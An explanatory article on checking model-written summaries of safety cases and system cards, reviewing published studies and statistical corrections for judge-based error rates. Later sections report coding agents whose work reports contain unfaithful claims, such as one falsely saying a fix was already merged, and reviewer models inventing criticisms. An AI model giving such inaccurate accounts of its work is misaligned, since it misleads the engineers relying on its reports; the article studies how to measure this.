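| The pipeline is indoors, at 15 to 25 °C | The system is safe on an outdoor pipeline in winter |
| Staff empty the pipeline before selecting maintenance mode | Maintenance mode is safe while the pipeline is under pressure |
| The trials took place at 20 °C | The trials covered every temperature at which the valve might work |

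The first mistake could be serious. In the laboratory report from an earlier section, the valve took longer than 200 ms in 3 of 10 trials at −10 °C. The safety case doesn't need those trials, because it covers only an indoor pipeline. A reader who doesn't know about that restriction has no reason to look for the trials.

A better summary would begin, "For an indoor pipeline at 15 to 25 °C, and provided that staff empty it before selecting maintenance mode, the shut-off system is acceptably safe." To catch the faulty version, the checker should receive the matching goal along with the context and assumptions of every goal above it, since C1 and A1 also limit G2 and G3. Checking the summary against a list of required facts, drawn up in advance, would also reveal the missing conditions.

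Real safety cases contain assumptions that a summary can just as easily omit. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, CAIN 2025) presents a safety case for the part of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. The case assumes that the car's data about its surroundings are accurate and current, that every obstacle is either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and that obstacles act independently. If a summary left out those assumptions, the case would seem to cover a deer on the road, or a child who runs after another child.

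### What the NASA survey found

In May 2025 two NASA engineers asked whether there was good evidence for using language models in this work. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal language, with some works proposing more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the idea worked. Those studies used three kinds of test, and some used more than one:

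- *Knowledge checks* quiz a model about the notation. One group asked 13 factual questions, such as whether an element can have several children, and six that required the model to write a piece of a diagram.
- *Replication checks* test whether a model can reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people have already written.
- *Comparative studies* look for the best model or prompt, usually by measuring how closely each output matches a human version.

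Quizzes on safety-case notation don't show that a model can argue well about a particular aircraft, and their answers are in manuals online. Replication checks, which compare a model's text with a human example, look more relevant, but Graydon and Lehman give two reasons to doubt them. The human examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating something it had seen. The examples were also small academic ones, which leave out much of what aviation standards require. In addition, a match shows only that two texts are alike. If the human version describes the system wrongly, a model that copies the mistake scores better than one that corrects it.

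In one of the replication checks, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from the safety cases for a drone's battery and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that analysts had recorded and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five new ones for the drone, including bird attacks, which do occur.

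The defeaters the model missed tended to question an unstated assumption. For example, the collider's safety case relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and the analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. Gohar and Lutz measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not what share of all its suggestions were sensible, so the study gives a kind of recall but not precision.

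Graydon and Lehman conclude that nobody had shown that language models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field. Their conclusion reflects the evidence in early 2025 and doesn't prove that models can't do the work. Current models are much stronger, but that doesn't fix a weak test, and newer training data may include even more of the published examples.

They also question whether human review is an adequate safeguard, because supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knew how well people supervise models. They add that any benefit from using a model should be compared with the benefit of simpler help, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

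### The tool builders' reply

Viger, who helped develop a tool that suggests defeaters, argues that this use carries little danger. The tool produces questions for engineers to review, so an invented defeater causes false doubt rather than false confidence. At worst, the engineers waste time or are too cautious.

Three reviewers assessed 171 of the tool's suggestions. They judged about 5% to be beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. About 52% contained a concrete description of the problem, where it was and why it mattered. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their safety cases. People and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed, which supports using the tool alongside human review.

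That is better evidence than a quiz, but it doesn't show whether the final safety cases were more complete than those the same people would have produced by spending the time with a checklist. Engineers may also become overconfident if they stop looking once they have dealt with the model's list. Viger's argument doesn't extend to models that write or summarise safety cases, because if a model invents an infrared sensor, the car looks safer than it is.

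*Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025) is a reply from Parasoft, which sells software testing tools. Kirilenko agrees that a qualified person must approve the final argument, and recommends linking everything a model writes to evidence that engineers can trace and rerun. Links make the second check much quicker but don't replace it, because a link from G3 to the valve report would work even if the report covered another valve.

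Kirilenko calls the time savings "very real" but gives no measurements. In one illustration, a model condenses a 50,000-line report on possible faults in a program into ten patterns in 45 seconds. Whether this is safe depends on how many serious faults the ten patterns would leave out.

People don't always write good safety cases either. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) suggests that engineers must justify using AI now but may later have to justify not using it. Knowing when that point has come would require comparing safety cases written by models and by people for the same systems, using a better measure than similarity to a human text.

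### Regenerating the Baidu Apollo case

The study by Odu and colleagues shows how hard that comparison is. They first wrote their safety case by hand, from public code and papers. It had 38 elements, including 15 goals and five pieces of evidence. Two of the researchers rated the draft on nine criteria and gave it an average of 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Their ratings agreed only moderately, and they then revised the draft together.

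GPT-4o then tried to produce the same case ten times, five with a detailed prompt and five with a short one. The detailed prompt included a template for the argument, information about Apollo, the rules of the notation and an example from another system. The table gives the average similarity to the human-written case, with a maximum score of 1.

| Measure | Detailed prompt | Short request |
|---|---|---|
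| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The improvement is large, but much of it may come from copying. The template was the one used for the human-written case, and the information about Apollo included material the researchers had prepared while writing that case. A model that filled in the template with this material would score well without working out anything about the car's safety.

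Odu and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model could outperform human experts. Their measures can't answer that, because any improvement on the human case would lower the score. The researchers acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed the human case. It also has gaps in its evidence. For instance, the researchers left out the log that would have recorded faulty behaviour in operation, because they assumed that nobody had detected any.

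A more useful test would start from the four checks. Engineers who know Apollo could compare each claim in the generated case with the code, design documents and test results, then count the false and unsupported claims. The result wouldn't depend on the quality of one human-written case.

### Do models recover content better than structure?

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares generated cases with human ones in more detail, treating each case as a graph with its elements as nodes and the links between them as edges. The data came from two earlier collections. The smaller matches the cases in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), in which GPT-4 generated 32 cases similar to two written by people. The larger has 185 generated cases and five human ones.

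The method first pairs each human node with at most one generated node, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. *Node recall* is the share of human nodes that have a partner:

node recall = number of paired human nodes / number of human nodes

The method then checks whether the links between paired nodes agree, which gives an *edge F1* score between 0 and 1. Node recall was 0.990 and 0.753 in the two collections, but edge F1 was 0.176 and 0.503. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that models capture the content of a safety case more reliably than its structure.

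The node recall figures don't support that conclusion, because the method can pair two nodes however little they have in common. Suppose a human-written case for the valve has ten nodes, and a model writes ten nodes about a toaster. If the texts are at all similar, the method pairs all ten, and node recall is 10/10. In practice, recall depends almost entirely on how many nodes each case has. It is about 1 if the generated case has at least as many nodes as the human one, and otherwise roughly the number of generated nodes divided by the number of human nodes.

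| Collection | Human nodes, average | Generated nodes, average | Recall expected from node counts alone | Reported recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 11.50 | 16.15 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 0.176 |
| Larger | 24.20 | 17.14 | 0.71 | 0.753 | 0.503 |

The expected and reported figures are close, and they needn't match exactly because the cases vary in size. The average similarity between texts was also very low, at 0.042 and 0.105 out of a maximum of 1. This is weak evidence because Ikhwantri and Marijan don't explain which pairs the average covers, but it doesn't show that the models recovered the content.

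The low edge scores are also hard to interpret. If the method pairs a human node with an unrelated generated one, the links around them won't match, so poor content can look like poor structure. The original collections didn't include links for the generated cases, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer them, and some errors may come from that step. Even a correct set of links could score badly, because there is often more than one good way to organise an argument.

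Their claim may still be true. To test it, people would first decide which nodes make the same claim, then compare only the links between those nodes, as given by the model that wrote the case.

The study also trained classifiers to tell human-written safety cases from generated ones, and the best were right 97% of the time. Always answering "generated" would have been right 85% of the time, since 61 of the 72 test cases were generated. The classifiers may also have scored well by recognising a format, since 39 of the 46 human cases in the full dataset were about drones and used a different format from all the generated ones. Knowing who wrote a safety case also doesn't show whether it is right.

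### Models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested models on the opposite task, reviewing safety cases that people had written. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed three safety cases and one security case, using four criteria from the GSN standard:

- *Argument comprehension*: a reader can trace how each claim connects to its evidence.
- *Well-formedness*: the case has no structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support.
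- *Expressive sufficiency*: the wording is complete and unambiguous.
- *Criticism and defeat*: the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion.

The study gave each model three prompts. The first described only the criterion. The second added rules requiring the model to name each faulty element, describe the problem and suggest a correction. The third also included an example of a human review. The study ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

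The models also rated the cases from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors). Their average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they hardly agreed on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, so it may make the models look more divided than they were. Even so, an engineer shouldn't rely on a single rating.

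One of the researchers then scored all the reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the averages over the four criteria for the prompt with rules and an example.

| Model | Informative | Coherent (free of invention) | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The models' reviews were detailed but only moderately useful, and some of the criticisms were invented. The safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers had two goals labelled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. The first had no evidence, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported this. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the second had plenty. The models also criticised elements that weren't in the case and objected to outside documents they hadn't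 been given.

Other criticisms were too generic to help, especially with the plain prompt. Even a comment that looks specific can be generic. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that if Apollo's testing logs didn't cover both design and operation, they might not support two of its goals. Yu and colleagues present this as a successful defeater, but one could write the same about almost any log. Finding out whether the objection is justified requires opening the log, which the model didn't have. A reviewer that sees only the safety case can check the argument, but not the evidence or the description of the system.

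The models also missed real problems. They usually found at least half of the duplicated labels, but not always all, and they overlooked some unsupported goals. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. Planting known faults, such as a missing piece of evidence or a circular argument, would have made that possible. All four models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

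### Testing summaries directly

None of these studies tested a summary of a safety case. The three uses in Graydon and Lehman's survey don't include summarising, and neither does Yu and colleagues' list of earlier work. Neither source lists a test that used summaries of AI *system cards*, in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found.

Summaries of system cards can have the same problem. Suppose a card reports that a model attempted no sabotage in 200 trials without internet access. Summarising this as "the model does not attempt sabotage" turns a result from one test into a general claim about the model's behaviour.

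An experiment could fill this gap as follows:

1. Collect full-length safety cases and system cards that the models can't have seen in training.
2. For each document, name a reader and a decision, such as whether to install the valve on a particular pipeline.
3. Have engineers list the conditions, assumptions, unsupported goals and known weaknesses that could change the decision. They should finish before anyone writes a summary.
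4. Have several models and some human experts write summaries of about the same length.
5. Have two people label each listed item as kept, weakened or missing, and check every claim in the summary against the document. They shouldn't know who wrote it.
6. Change one condition in a copy of each document, request new summaries, and see whether they follow the change.
7. Randomly give other engineers either a summary or the full document, and ask them to judge specific uses. "The document doesn't settle this" should be one of the answers.

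The last step measures how much harm a missing condition can do. If 12% of the engineers with a summary approve the indoor valve for a pipeline at −10 °C, compared with 4% of those with the full case, the summary has raised the rate of unsafe approvals by 8 percentage points. Results for the summaries written by people would show how much of that increase comes from shortening a long document and how much from using a model. If the document is a developer's own system card, people outside the company should list the important limits, because the developer has an interest in keeping that list short.

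## Turning checks into an error rate and a decision

A checker produces a list of alarms, but the evaluator usually wants to know how many of the descriptions are wrong and which ones someone should read again. Both answers depend on how common errors are, how often the checker misses them, and how often it raises false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

A checker's precision depends on its recall (r), its *specificity* (s), which is the share of faithful descriptions that it passes, and the base rate (b), which is the share of all descriptions that are wrong. The checker correctly flags a share b × r of all descriptions and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × (1 − s), so:

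precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × (1 − s))

*CASCADE*, the tool that tests code against its documentation, had a recall of 0.21 and a specificity of about 0.96. The table applies those figures to 10,000 descriptions.

| Base rate | Wrong descriptions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,050 | 200 | 84% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 210 | 360 | 37% |
| 1.7% | 170 | 36 | 393 | 8% |

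The measured precision was 0.88 on balanced data and 0.39 when 10% of the pairs were mismatched, close to the first two rows. Precision fell because the second test had nine sound pairs to flag by mistake for every mismatched pair, instead of one, and not because the tool got worse. The 1.7% is the share of agents' pull request descriptions that a formula flagged as mismatched, and is used here only as an example of a low base rate.

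When errors are rare, specificity matters more than recall. At a base rate of 1.7% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, catching every error would raise precision only to 30%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would raise precision to 48%, even if the check caught no more errors than before.

Specificity can also change from one collection to another. In the nine open-source projects with detailed results, *CASCADE* raised 44 false alarms on 7,756 functions, or about 0.6%. At the test set's rate of 3.8%, it would have raised nearly 300. The comparison is rough because the project runs mostly used an older model and earlier versions of the tool.

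### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The share of descriptions that a checker flags (f) isn't the error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for checkers:

error rate = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

The numerator is the share of descriptions the checker flags minus its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags faithful descriptions. The denominator is the rate at which it flags wrong descriptions minus the false-alarm rate.

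The judge from the earlier example caught 32 of 40 errors and passed 152 of 160 faithful claims, so its recall is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95. If it flags 220 of 2,000 new claims, or 11%, the corrected error rate is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.75, or 8%, which is 160 real errors. The judge would catch 128 of them and wrongly flag 92 of the 1,840 faithful claims, which adds up to the 220 flagged.

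The confidence interval around the 8% runs from about 2.5% to 12.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula, which accounts for uncertainty from both the new claims and the labelled ones. Running the judge on more new claims would barely narrow the interval, because about four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 160 faithful claims.

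Lee and colleagues also show that the correction still works when errors are more common in the labelled set than in the new material. An evaluator can therefore use a test set with extra errors, provided those errors are as hard to catch as natural ones, which planted errors may not be.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula gives a negative error rate if the checker flags a smaller share of descriptions than its assumed false-alarm rate. In the nine projects, for example, *CASCADE* flagged 74 functions, or just under 1%. With the recall and specificity from its test set, the formula gives a corrected error rate of about −16%.

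Too few labels can have the same effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's verdicts on whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces any negative result with zero. That avoids an impossible figure, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that there were no cases.

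A weak checker makes the correction unstable. The formula's denominator, r + s − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags wrong and faithful descriptions equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.17, as in *CASCADE*'s test set, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected rate by about six points.

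The most misleading error is to correct one model's results using another model's labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared labels put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. No single correction could suit both models, because the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. An evaluator comparing two models' descriptions therefore needs labelled examples from each model.

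### Combining machine verdicts with a random human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating recall and specificity. The checker judges a large collection, people label a random sample from it, and the evaluator measures how far the checker's count is off in that sample:

error rate = flagged share in the collection + (human error rate − flagged share in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 11% of 1,800 claims. People label another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same collection, and find errors in 9%. The judge flags 12% of those 200, so it overcounts by 3 points on this sample. Subtracting that from the first figure gives an estimated error rate of 11% − 3% = 8%.

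A refinement adjusts how much weight (λ) the machine verdicts get:

error rate = human error rate + λ × (flagged share in the collection − flagged share in the sample)

This formula is the same as the first when λ = 1 and does not use the judge's verdicts when λ = 0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of each method. The table applies its formulas to this example, assuming a true error rate of 8% and the same judge accuracy as before.

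| Method, with 200 random human labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.5) | ±3.0 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. With the best weight, the judge is worth about 120 extra human labels. That fits the rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) that a judge multiplies the value of the human labels by about 1.5 if the squared correlation between judge and human labels is 0.4. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

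The claims that people label must be a random sample. If they label only flagged claims, they will find the false alarms but none of the missed errors. Arawjo's software doesn't give results with fewer than 15 human labels. That is a bare minimum, since 15 claims would contain only about one error at an error rate of 8%.

Judge scores still need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores found differences that didn't exist. For ratings on a scale, this happened most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

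If the checker gives a score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can sort the claims into bands by score, have people label a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and average the human labels, weighting each band by its size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on human preferences between answers and on whether cited evidence supported an answer. With ten bands, the best further correction they tried reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main tests, so most evaluators could reasonably use this simpler method without further correction.

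### From claims to whole reports

If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with n claims contains at least one error with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The coding agents' work reports that Yang and colleagues studied don't fit this formula. About 484 of 2,356 claims (20.5%) were unfaithful, and the reports averaged 5.8 claims each. If errors were independent, about 73% of reports would contain at least one, but people found errors in only 37%. The table compares the 435 reports with the results expected if errors were independent and each report had six claims.

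| Unfaithful claims in the report | Predicted if independent | Found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 63% (273 reports) |
| One | 39% | 14% (62) |
| Two | 25% | 10% (43) |
| Three or more | 11% | 13% (57) |

The errors are concentrated in some of the reports. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for 62 + 86 = 148 of the unfaithful claims, so the other 57 reports must contain at least 336, an average of nearly six each. This is partly because longer reports have more chances to go wrong. A single mistake can also make several claims false. For example, if an agent tests the wrong version of a program, every result it reports from that test may be wrong.

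Someone who knew only that 37% of reports had an error, and assumed that errors were independent, would estimate that about 8% of claims had an error, instead of 20.5%.

Clustering also widens the margin of error on the claim rate. If all 2,356 claims were independent, the margin on 20.5% would be ±1.6 points. If their 409 reports were equally long and each was entirely right or entirely wrong, it would be ±3.9 points. A common way to account for clustering is the *bootstrap*, in which a program repeatedly draws random samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. It should draw whole reports, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared detectors, so that each report's claims stay together.

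### How many clean samples are enough

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the description has none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*.

| Error-free random samples | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
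| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one error turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so keeping it at 1% takes about 470 samples.

The rule assumes that the check catches every error. If a checker with recall r raises no alarms on n descriptions, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(n × r). For example, if a checker with a recall of 0.21 raises no alarms on 300 descriptions, this shows only that the error rate is probably below about 5%.

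Severe errors need their own count, because a wrong batch number and a wrong safety limit add equally to an overall error rate. The miscounted to-do list in Yang and colleagues' study did little harm, because the items were fine. In another case from the study, an agent said that a fix was "already on that PR", although the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. Someone who believed that could have released the program without the fix.

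The evaluator should define "severe" before labelling starts, for instance as any error that could lead an engineer to install the wrong valve. If people then find 12 minor errors and no severe ones in 300 descriptions, the overall error rate is 4% and the severe error rate is probably below 1%. To show that severe errors affect fewer than one description in a thousand, they would need to check about 3,000 descriptions and find no severe errors.

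### Choosing a threshold

Many checkers give a score, and the evaluator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Let M be the cost of missing an error and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging a claim is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong is above:

F / (F + M)

If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, someone should look at any claim with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. Few checkers give probabilities that reliable, so in practice the evaluator compares the checker's settings on labelled data.

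*CASCADE* has a loose setting, which relies on its tests alone, and a strict one, which also checks those tests against new code. On the balanced test set, the strict setting missed 26 more mismatches than the loose one but raised 25 fewer false alarms. As mismatches become rarer, the strict setting avoids more false alarms for each extra mismatch it misses. The table assumes that each setting's recall and false-alarm rate stay constant.

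| Base rate | The loose setting is better if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 false alarm |
| 10% | 9 false alarms |
| 1.7% | 56 false alarms |

The strict setting may be the better choice for a minor flaw in a library's documentation, but missing an error in a valve's closing time could easily be worse than spending five minutes on each of 56 checks.

Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, as Gong and colleagues did for pull request descriptions, ignores these consequences. As with a judge's prompt, the evaluator should choose the threshold without using the labels set aside for measuring accuracy.

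### What an evaluation report must state

An error rate means little without the details behind it. The entries below continue the valve example, using the Rogan-Gladen correction.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Artefact | Valve specification, third edition, with all published corrections |
| Descriptions | Summaries by one named model, all from the same prompt |
| Unit | Single claims, with the rate for whole summaries given separately |
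| Error rules | Six categories; a dropped condition counts as an overstatement; undecidable claims excluded and counted |
| Checker | Named judge model and prompt; caught 32 of 40 errors and passed 152 of 160 faithful claims |
| Rate | 11% flagged, 8% after correction |
| Interval | 2.5% to 12.6%, treating claims as independent |
| Severe errors | None in 300 summaries checked by people, so probably below 1% |

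The evaluation report should also state which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. Gong and colleagues give an interval of 1.6% to 1.9% for their rate of 1.7%. This covers the uncertainty from sampling pull requests but not the formula's mistakes. They acknowledge that tuning the threshold on labelled examples weakens any claim about the absolute rate.

If the checker is weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. If J is near zero, the evaluation report may have to use only the human labels and give a wider interval.
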